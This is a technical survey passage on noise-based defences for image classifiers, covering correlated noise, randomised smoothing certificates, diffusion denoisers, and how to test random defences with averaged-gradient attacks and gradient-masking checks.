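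Eustratiadis and colleagues found that clean accuracy barely changed, while accuracy under PGD was 71.4% with correlated noise and 55.9% with independent noise. Their attack averaged over 50 draws, which makes this a stronger test than most. Even so, the 71.4% figure is unreliable. Square, a black-box attack that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that work, reduced accuracy to 49.0% at 8/255, while PGD with 100 random restarts left it at 71.2%. PGD uses the network's weights and Square does not, so PGD's weaker result is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

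The cause here may be very small gradients rather than random ones. The noise enters after all the nonlinear layers, so an attacker can remove it and compute gradients without it. But training has to produce very wide margins to overcome the noise, and wide margins shrink the gradient of cross-entropy almost to zero. An attack that targets the scores directly instead of the cross-entropy loss would test this explanation.

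### Shaping noise from altered images

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, took the correlations from the network's own responses instead of learning them by backpropagation. They used a small network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST:

1. Run clean training images and altered copies through the trained network.
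2. At one chosen layer, subtract the clean activations from the altered ones and compute the covariance of the differences.
3. Scale this covariance to a chosen average variance per activation.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer, and retrain the later layers on clean images with Gaussian noise of this covariance.

The noise is then strongest in the directions the alteration moves the activations, so the later layers learn to ignore those directions. The noise is also added at prediction time.

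The table compares three kinds of noise at the second convolutional layer, with the same average variance within each row. "Independent" noise keeps the measured strength for each activation but drops the correlations. The attacks have an ℓ∞ size of 0.16, about five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Alteration | Correlated | Independent | Equal strength | No noise |
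|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Only correlated noise helped against blur, rotation and covered patches. These results are easier to trust than those under attack, because these alterations do not depend on gradients, so misleading gradients cannot weaken them.

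Noise worked best in the convolutional layers, but the best kind depended on the layer. Under AutoPGD at 0.10, correlated noise in the second layer gave 54% accuracy, compared with 37% for independent noise. In the first layer, independent noise was better, at 56% compared with 49% for correlated noise. Stronger noise helped against white-box attacks but lowered clean accuracy. With motion blur of medium severity, raising the noise variance from 0.5 to 2.0 reduced accuracy from 70% to 64%.

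Covariances from PGD, AutoPGD and a one-step attack gave almost the same protection, whichever of the three attacks was used to test the network. A covariance from images with plain Gaussian noise also worked, giving 33% accuracy under AutoPGD at 0.18, compared with 25% for a covariance from AutoPGD itself. Engineers may therefore not need to run any attacks to get a useful covariance. But noise fitted to blur, rotation or covered patches helped little with other alterations, so it suits cases where the kind of damage is known in advance.

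Correlated noise led independent noise by 25 points under AutoPGD but, unexpectedly, by only 4 under the Square attack, and independent noise was better at smaller perturbation sizes. Square uses no gradients, so part of the lead under AutoPGD may come from the noise disrupting the gradients that AutoPGD relies on. Averaging gradients over the noise would help to settle this, but Preble and colleagues do not report doing so. They also leave open whether other black-box attacks would give similar results.

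Correlated noise again did better than the alternatives in a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, once its strength was tuned. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training was still clearly stronger, with 74% accuracy under PGD at 0.10 compared with 57% for correlated noise. Structured noise is therefore most promising for known kinds of image damage, while adversarial training remains the better first choice against attacks.

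## Obtaining a guarantee from a vote under noise

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority class. It then uses the size of the majority to calculate a distance within which no perturbation can change the result, with a small, stated chance that this guarantee is wrong. The calculation needs no information about the network's weights or architecture, so it works for networks of any size. An early version produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet.

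### PixelDP

The first guarantee of this kind came from differential privacy, a theory for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any single record. A randomised calculation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of outcomes,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

In this formula, ε and δ are small numbers that set the strength of the privacy. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated the image as the database and a perturbation of length up to L as the change in it. Their method, PixelDP, adds a noise layer near the start of the network. Whatever the later layers calculate from the noisy values remains private, so a perturbation can change the average score of each class only by a limited amount. If the top class has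 an average score of p_A and the runner-up p_B, the prediction cannot change as long as

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

For Gaussian noise on the pixels, the required standard deviation is L·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where L is the maximum perturbation length and ε is at most 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.25 covers perturbations up to a length of about 0.10. If one other class has all the remaining probability, the top class then needs an average score above about 0.90.

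Noise can also be added after the first convolution, if training keeps that layer's spectral norm at 1 or below. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, placed in front of an existing Inception v3. Clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy was 59% at a radius of 0.09. A certificate typically needed about 300 noisy passes, while a prediction alone needed only 25.

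### The certified radius

PixelDP's radius is much smaller than it needs to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the class probabilities can justify. Let p_A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The most common class then stays the same under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

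R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If p_A is at least p, no other class can have more than 1 − p, and the formula simplifies to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. For the same values, PixelDP's condition can certify a radius of at most about 0.10, with the best choice of ε and δ.

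No proof can guarantee a radius larger than R without knowing more about the network. For any longer perturbation, Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier with the same class probabilities whose majority class changes under that perturbation. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, still describes this type of analysis as more effective than analyses based on differential privacy.

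### Why the network's own slopes do not matter

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof that connects smoothing with Lipschitz constants. Let p(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x is classified as A, and let u be any unit vector.

1. As x moves along u, p changes at the rate E(h·Z)/σ. Here Z is the noise along u divided by σ, and h is 1 for copies in class A and 0 for all others.
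2. For a given p, this rate is highest if class A contains exactly the copies with the largest Z. Exchanging any of them for copies with a smaller Z would lower the average.
3. These are the copies with Z above −Φ⁻¹(p). For them, E(h·Z) equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. So p changes at a rate of at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ.
4. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the two shows that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

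The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the network is. In this sense smoothing is also a Lipschitz method, but the limit comes from averaging over noise rather than from constraints on the weights. Φ⁻¹(p) serves as the margin. Class A keeps its majority as long as Φ⁻¹(p) is positive, and the input must move a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p) to bring it to zero.

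Applying Φ⁻¹ makes the certificate larger because it uses the fact that an averaged probability close to 1 can only change slowly. The earlier limit on the slope of this probability, 1/(σ√(2π)), would by itself give a radius of 0.25 in the example instead of 0.32, and at σ = 0.25 it could never give more than 0.31, even for a unanimous vote.

### The procedure

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

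1. Choose σ and train the network on images with Gaussian noise of that strength.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class, A.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of A. The method allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
5. If p is above 0.5, return class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

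Steps 2 and 3 use separate samples to avoid bias. With shared samples, a class that won the first vote partly by luck would have the same luck counted in its favour again. If A gets 90,300 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.900 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.32.

The number of samples limits the radius even if every copy votes for A. With n unanimous votes and an error rate of α, the lower bound on A's probability is α^(1/n). For α = 0.1% and σ = 0.25, the radius has the following limits.

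| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

Going from 100,000 to a million votes takes ten times as much computation and adds only 0.14 to the largest possible radius. An engineer has to increase σ to certify much larger radii.

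But stronger noise also makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.0. Weak noise certifies more images at small radii but none at large ones. Of these three settings, σ = 0.25 was best for a radius of 0.5, and σ = 1.0 was best for a radius of 3.0. A reasonable first choice is therefore a σ between a third and a half of the required radius.

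### Adversarial training for the vote

The proof holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if most noisy copies get the right label. Salman and colleagues improved the vote through adversarial training. Their attack looks for a perturbation that raises

−log(average probability of the correct class),

where the average is over several noise draws. Cohen and colleagues had tried raising the average of −log p instead, but the resulting attack was ineffective. The difference matters because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. If one of two draws is already misclassified, lowering its p from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 2.3 but lowers the average probability by only 0.005. An attack on the average loss can therefore waste its effort on draws that were already wrong.

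In each training step, Salman and colleagues drew one to eight noise samples per image and ran a short attack using the gradient of this loss. They then trained the network on the perturbed image with the same noise samples added. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave clearly smaller certified radii because its attacks did not target the vote.

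### Removing the noise before classifying

Training a special network for each noise level takes time, and such networks are less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers. Denoised smoothing, a 2020 method, passes each noisy copy through a network that removes noise, then through an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies because the two networks together count as one base classifier. The first version certified only 33% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

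Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step, so they have already learned to clean up noisy images. The method works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image.
2. Find the stage of the diffusion process with the same ratio of noise to image. If a is the share of the variance that belongs to the image at that stage, this means (1 − a)/a = σ². Multiply the noisy image by √a.
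3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary network.

The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.25 on the usual scale becomes 0.5. This gives a = 0.8, and step 2 multiplies the noisy image by 0.89. Running the model once was faster and more accurate than removing the noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues suspect that each further step loses information about the original image because it adds fresh noise.

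The table shows how certified accuracy on ImageNet improved, with clean accuracy in brackets. The figures come from a comparison by Carlini and colleagues, who used 10,000 noisy copies per image, while the two earlier methods used 100,000.

| Radius | σ | Training with noise (2019) | Adversarial training (2019) | Diffusion denoiser (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% (67%) | 56% (65%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
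| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% (57%) | 37% (54%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% (44%) | 20% (40%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The diffusion method needed no new training, but its two networks together have 857 million parameters and had been trained on additional data. Its advantage is largest at small radii. At a radius of 3.0, the best of the other methods in the comparison reached 23.4%.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) improved on these results by retraining the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew with σ, so the classifier's inputs became less like the images it was trained on. For each training image, the method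 draws random noise, adjusts it to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, and trains the classifier on the result. Certified accuracy exceeded the previous best on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to many denoising steps and adapts them to the image. The standard proof does not cover such a process, so the method uses differential privacy to combine the guarantees of the individual steps.

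### Comparison with Lipschitz-bounded networks

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks currently give the best certified results for ℓ2 perturbations. At larger radii, smoothing certifies more images than Lipschitz-bounded networks do. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, the diffusion method certified 54.3% of images with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, compared with 22.4% for the largest *LipNeXt* network in 2026. Extra data explains only part of this gap, since Cohen and colleagues had already reached 37% without it.

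The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10. Without extra data, the best smoothing method in Carlini and colleagues' comparison certified 60.4% of test images at a radius of 0.5. The best Lipschitz-bounded network described earlier certified 49.0% at a smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). But a Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one forward pass to certify an input, and its certificate has no sampling error.

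Smoothing needs far more passes, typically tens to hundreds of thousands for each certificate according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100 graphics card, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. Predictions without a certificate are much quicker, because a hundred copies are often enough to identify the majority class.

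### Abstentions and false certificates

A smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Abstention can be more common during certification. When Salman and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues' best network abstained on 29.5% of images during certification and their own abstained on 5.8%.

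An attacker can also cause abstentions. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may reduce the majority to barely more than half, which a limited number of votes cannot confirm. The guarantee rules out a different majority class but not an abstention, so an application needs a fallback, such as sending undecided images to a person.

With an error rate of 0.1%, certifying 10,000 images produces at most ten false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that a lower error rate would require far more samples. But the error rate can be reduced substantially without more samples and with little loss of radius. With 90,300 votes out of 100,000 and σ = 0.25, reducing it from 0.1% to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.320 to 0.318. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy hardly depended on the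 error rate.

The error rate can't reach zero, and the calculation assumes that the attacker cannot influence the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that an attacker can raise the chance of a false certificate by submitting the same image many times or by gaining control of the random number generator.

### Weak guarantees for ℓ∞ perturbations

Changing each of d input values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to R/√d, which is very small for large images.

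| Image and ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, 1/255 | 1.52 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, 4/255 | 6.09 |

Using this conversion, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 38.2% of ImageNet images at 1/255. Their best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which also covers the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, 4/255 cannot be certified with σ = 1.0, because even 100,000 unanimous votes guarantee an ℓ2 radius of only 3.8.

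Cohen and colleagues proved that the perturbations Gaussian smoothing can rule out from the class probabilities alone form exactly an ℓ2 ball. To cover an ℓ∞ box, the ball has to reach the box's corners, so a cleverer conversion would not help. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports that converting Gaussian certificates this way gives the best certified ℓ∞ results.

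Larger images can make up for part of the loss because they tolerate stronger noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter. In principle, σ could therefore grow in proportion to the image's width, just as √d does. But a network that relies on this averaging loses the fine detail that made the larger image useful. At σ = 1.0, the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' classifier on ImageNet had already dropped to 44%.

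### How smoothing differs from a self-ensemble

The self-ensemble of Liu and colleagues, with noise of 0.2 on the pixels and more inside the network, returns a class without a radius.

A network with internal noise can still be certified. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so an engineer could treat everything after the pixel noise as the base classifier, count the votes and report a radius of 0.2·Φ⁻¹(p). The 0.2 is σ, which includes only the pixel noise. Noise in later layers would increase the radius only if it made the vote more one-sided. Lecuyer and colleagues likewise argue that one noise layer of the right strength is enough for a guarantee.

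The ten or so passes that give a self-ensemble good clean accuracy are far too few for a useful guarantee. Even if all ten agree, the lower bound on p is 0.501 and the radius is about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step in a single pixel value. If 100 passes all agreed, the radius would be 0.30. If all the noise is inside the network, as in some forms of parametric noise injection, a certificate also needs a Lipschitz bound for the layers before the first noise layer, as in PixelDP.

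## Testing a defence whose predictions are random

An attack that follows a single noisy gradient at each step makes a random network look more robust than it is. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from many random draws of the noise. When researchers re-tested random defences with EOT, most lost much of their reported advantage, and some were less robust than similar networks without noise.

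### Noisy gradients with a clear average

PGD usually uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to one pixel value has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across random draws. Four draws might give slopes of 1.3, −0.8, 0.2 and −0.3. An attack that follows each one in turn moves the pixel up twice and down twice, which returns it to its starting value. Averaging the four slopes gives 0.1, which has the correct sign.

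If the slopes follow a normal distribution, averaging more draws improves the attack as follows.

| Draws averaged per step | Steps in the right direction | Net movement, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 25 | 69% | 38% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

With one draw per step, the attack needs about 125 steps on average to move the pixel as far as ten noise-free steps would. An ordinary ten-step test therefore stops long before it finds the worst perturbation.

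EOT replaces the single gradient with

(1/m) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(x, zᵢ), y),

where z₁ to z_m are fresh draws of the noise. This estimates the gradient of the average loss without bias.

Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to attack stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off random neurons in every layer. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a perturbation size of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

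Another defence randomly resized each ImageNet picture and padded it with zeros. Its inventors had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

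### Parametric noise injection under averaged gradients

The re-test by Popovic and colleagues is the most informative because it compared parametric noise injection with the same network without noise. They trained all their ResNet-50 networks adversarially from scratch on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Their PGD attack took ten steps and restarted from five random points. The table gives results at 4/255.

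| Noise | Clean | PGD, 1 draw per step | PGD, 25 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 50.94% | same as for 1 draw |
| Weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one strength per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Activations, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Activations, one strength per channel | 81.92% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

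With the standard setting of one strength per layer, noise appeared to raise robust accuracy by 9.7 percentage points under ordinary PGD, but lowered it by 6.4 when the attack averaged gradients over random draws (EOT). All five versions did better than the noise-free network under ordinary PGD and worse under EOT. The same reversal occurred at 2/255, where accuracy was 65.44% without noise, 70.26% with noise under ordinary PGD and 62.70% with noise under EOT. It also occurred in DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000 classes. At 4/255, the figures were 27.24%, 31.07% and 25.90%, although EOT averaged only five draws.

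Noise also raised clean accuracy by up to four points, probably because it weakened the attack used in training as well as the one used in testing. The networks would then have trained on easier perturbations, which usually raises clean accuracy and reduces robustness.

Parametric noise injection had already passed the usual check for gradient masking. This check comes from Athalye and colleagues, who listed five warning signs:

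1. One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation size still fail on some images.
4. Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where gradient-based attacks find none.
5. Allowing larger perturbations does not make attacks more successful.

These signs appear when gradients are so misleading that an attack fails. A noisy network's gradients still point slightly in the right direction on average, so more steps and larger perturbations still help, and a white-box attack can still beat a black-box one. The network therefore shows none of the signs, even though the attack is much weaker than it could be.

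Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs of gradient masking might not cover every case, but many later researchers treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not mask gradients. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the check, but caution that even then it may miss some masking.

The old five-point check is still used. In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) added noise to the inputs of spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate through binary pulses. They reported that their method passed all five points, yet EOT lowered one network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 58.94% to 48.93%. The network kept some robustness, but it had been overestimated by ten percentage points despite the passed check.

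### The self-ensemble and random image transformations

The random self-ensemble held up better than parametric noise injection when re-tested. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that averaging ten draws per step lowered its accuracy by about 10 points more than ordinary PGD did, and that further draws had a diminishing effect. The noise had therefore hidden part of the gradient, but averaging did not defeat the defence. On ResNet-20, they found that an adversarially trained network was more robust than the self-ensemble under PGD but less robust under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

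*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) compared 16 defences, including the self-ensemble, under 15 attacks. The self-ensemble classified 86.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarially trained networks were the most robust overall, but random defences were generally better than others at resisting black-box attacks that query the network. The ranking of two defences could change with the perturbation size or the number of attack steps. A single accuracy figure can therefore favour either defence, and a curve of accuracy over several perturbation sizes is more informative.

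Defences that transform the image at random have done much worse. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random sequence of transformations, such as blurring, cropping and JPEG compression. The paper that introduced it reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet. Some of the transformations have no useful gradient, so the attack in that paper used gradients from small networks trained to imitate them.

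Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, showed that the imitations were the weak point of this test. They rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it at 16/255 with EOT. The attack through the imitations left 52.3% accuracy, while using exact gradients wherever they existed left 25.2%. Even treating every transformation as if it left the image unchanged worked better than the imitations, with 36.5% accuracy remaining. A network whose outputs each depend on a small neighbourhood of pixels cannot imitate a crop that moves pixels a long way, and one bad imitation can spoil the gradient of the whole sequence.

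The researchers then built the strongest defence of this kind that they could, using only differentiable transformations and an automatic search for their settings. Standard EOT left it with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette. Three changes to the attack reduced this to 6.3%:

- It averaged the scores over the draws, then raised the highest wrong score relative to the correct one, instead of averaging the cross-entropy loss.
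- It halved the gradient that passes through each residual block, which gave more weight to the direct connections between layers.
- It combined several running averages of past gradients, some with a longer memory than others.

Accuracy fell to 23% with only the running averages and to 51% with only the other two changes. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the strongest attacks had the least variation between gradient estimates. A running average reduces this variation by reusing draws from earlier steps, so it needs almost no extra computation.

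On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the improved attack lowered accuracy to 29.9%, compared with 33.8% under standard EOT, so standard EOT was already nearly as strong. Adding adversarial training raised the defence's accuracy to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% of an adversarially trained network without random transformations. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that BaRT's accuracy fell below 10% on two ImageNet architectures under attacks adapted to the defence.

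### Rough loss surfaces

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over the defence's noise, but only at a single image. If the loss has many small bumps around that image, even the exact average can point away from the direction in which the loss rises overall. For example, the loss x + 0.1·sin(100x) rises by about 1 for every unit of x, but its slope is negative at nearly half of all points. Averaging the slope over points scattered around x with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a value very close to 1.

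*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack based on this principle. At each step, the attack samples m points near the current image, draws the noise n times at each point, and averages all m·n gradients. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-18 networks after 100 attack steps.

| Defence | PGD | PGD with smoothing |
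|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| k-winners-take-all (no randomness) | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Weight-covariance alignment was an earlier defence by members of the same team. The last row shows that a rough surface can also protect a network that uses no noise. The defence in that row keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps whenever the set of kept activations changes. Averaging over noise draws would not help an attacker against it.

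Smoothing probably adds less when the noise is added to the pixels, because each draw already moves the image to a nearby point. It should matter most when the noise is in the weights or later layers.

### A test protocol

These re-tests suggest a procedure for anyone evaluating a random defence:

1. Decide whether the defence predicts from one draw or from an average of many, and test that rule.
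2. Train the same network in the same way without noise, and attack it too.
3. Attack with averaged, exact gradients. Increase the number of draws and steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. Add black-box attacks with averaged queries, and transfer attacks from other networks.
5. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
6. Classify the finished adversarial images again with fresh noise, several times, and report the variation.

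The decision rule matters because a random network also makes errors by chance. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, studied a defence that cleans each image with a random process before classification. For many images, the predicted class changed between runs when they averaged about ten passes, but was consistently correct when they averaged about 150. An attack that stops at the first error can therefore record a chance error as a success. If each averaged prediction has a 2% chance of error, 100 checks will produce at least one error 87% of the time, even if the perturbation has no effect.

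Using too few random draws to estimate the gradient therefore makes a defence look stronger, while using too few to judge whether an attack succeeded can make it look weaker. To avoid chance successes, Sitawarin and colleagues created each adversarial image once and classified it in ten independent runs. They reported the mean with a 95% confidence interval, which was 6.34% ± 0.35 for their Imagenette defence.

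AutoAttack is poorly suited to this kind of test because its component attacks usually stop after one misclassification, so they may never search for a perturbation that works under most draws. Its random mode averages 20 draws per step, but on the same Imagenette defence it reduced accuracy only from 89.0% to 88.6%, while the specialised attack reduced it to 6.3%.

The number of attack steps should be chosen as carefully as the number of draws. Ten PGD steps often come close to the strongest known attack on a deterministic network, but Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 on a randomised one before accuracy levelled off. At 20 draws per step, 1,000 steps require 20,000 gradient calculations per image. A practical stopping rule is to double the draws and the steps separately until neither change lowers accuracy by more than the variation between runs. If this takes too much compute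 for the full test set, a thorough attack on a random subset is more useful than a weak attack on the full set.

Black-box attacks can fail against random networks for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The Boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. When Dziedzic and Krishnan used it on the self-ensemble, only about 20% of the starting images were still misclassified on the next run, because the boundary had moved. Repeating each query would help, but it would make an already slow attack several times slower.

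Averaging repeated queries can make an attack much more successful. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a version of the Square attack that did this succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier noise-based defence and about 70% against two others. However, averaging does not remove a fixed distortion. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shifts the scores in a consistent, misleading direction. The evaluation therefore also uses an attack that tries to learn the defence's pattern, and the main result is the worse of the two outcomes.

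### Whether averaged gradients are strong enough

Researchers still disagree about what EOT measures. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked a diffusion purification defence on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. This type of defence adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and classifies the result.

| Attack | Accuracy |
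|---|---|
| PGD, fresh noise at each step | 71.9% |
| PGD with averaged gradients (EOT) | 59.3% |
| PGD, with the same fixed noise in the attack and the test | 23.7% |

Liu and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimises a perturbation against the average of many random networks but is tested on only one. The perturbations it found had an average correlation of only 0.17 with those designed for a fixed draw of the random network. Perturbations designed for two different draws had a correlation of 0.08, and the classifier was still 77.4% accurate when an attack designed for one draw was tested on another.

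The 23.7% figure shows how much this defence depends on keeping its random numbers secret. It does not show that EOT is a poor attack under the usual threat model, in which they stay secret. If perturbations rarely carry over from one random draw to another, there may be no perturbation that works against most draws. The mismatch between the tested function and the average that EOT targets also shrinks when the classifier averages many passes, as the self-ensemble does.

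Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, give a theoretical account of the same mismatch between the random draws used by the attack and those used for the prediction. Because the two sets differ, more attack draws make the attack stronger but cannot fully remove the effect of the randomness. They also conclude that the number of passes at prediction time does not affect robustness. Liu and colleagues measured a gain of about 8 points from 50 passes under weak attacks, which seems to contradict this, although some of the gain may reflect fewer chance errors.

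In practice, the quality of the attack can matter more than this argument. DiffPure, the best-known form of diffusion purification, had 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in its original paper. According to Liu and Wei, two later evaluations measured 46.84% and 45.83%, and the first used EOT with full gradients through the diffusion process. Another team fixed the randomness and measured 16.8%. It makes sense to report results with both secret and fixed noise, because the fixed-noise result indicates how accurate the defended classifier would be if an attacker could predict the random numbers.

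The defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) shows why tests should include transfer attacks. It is a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators with random starting states, and it was trained without adversarial training. The table gives its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 86.81% |
| Square attack | 81.81% |
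| AutoAttack, random mode, 20 draws | 76.63% |
| PGD with 100 steps, 5 draws | 76.10% |
| Transfer attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The transfer attack used no information about the defended network, yet it lowered accuracy the most, to 70.59%. An attacker who knows the network can use the same images, so the network's true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy below their AutoAttack result. They also note that accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps and that the Square attack was weaker than AutoAttack, both of which suggest that the gradients are useful. But parametric noise injection had passed similar checks, and a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones is the second warning sign on the old list.

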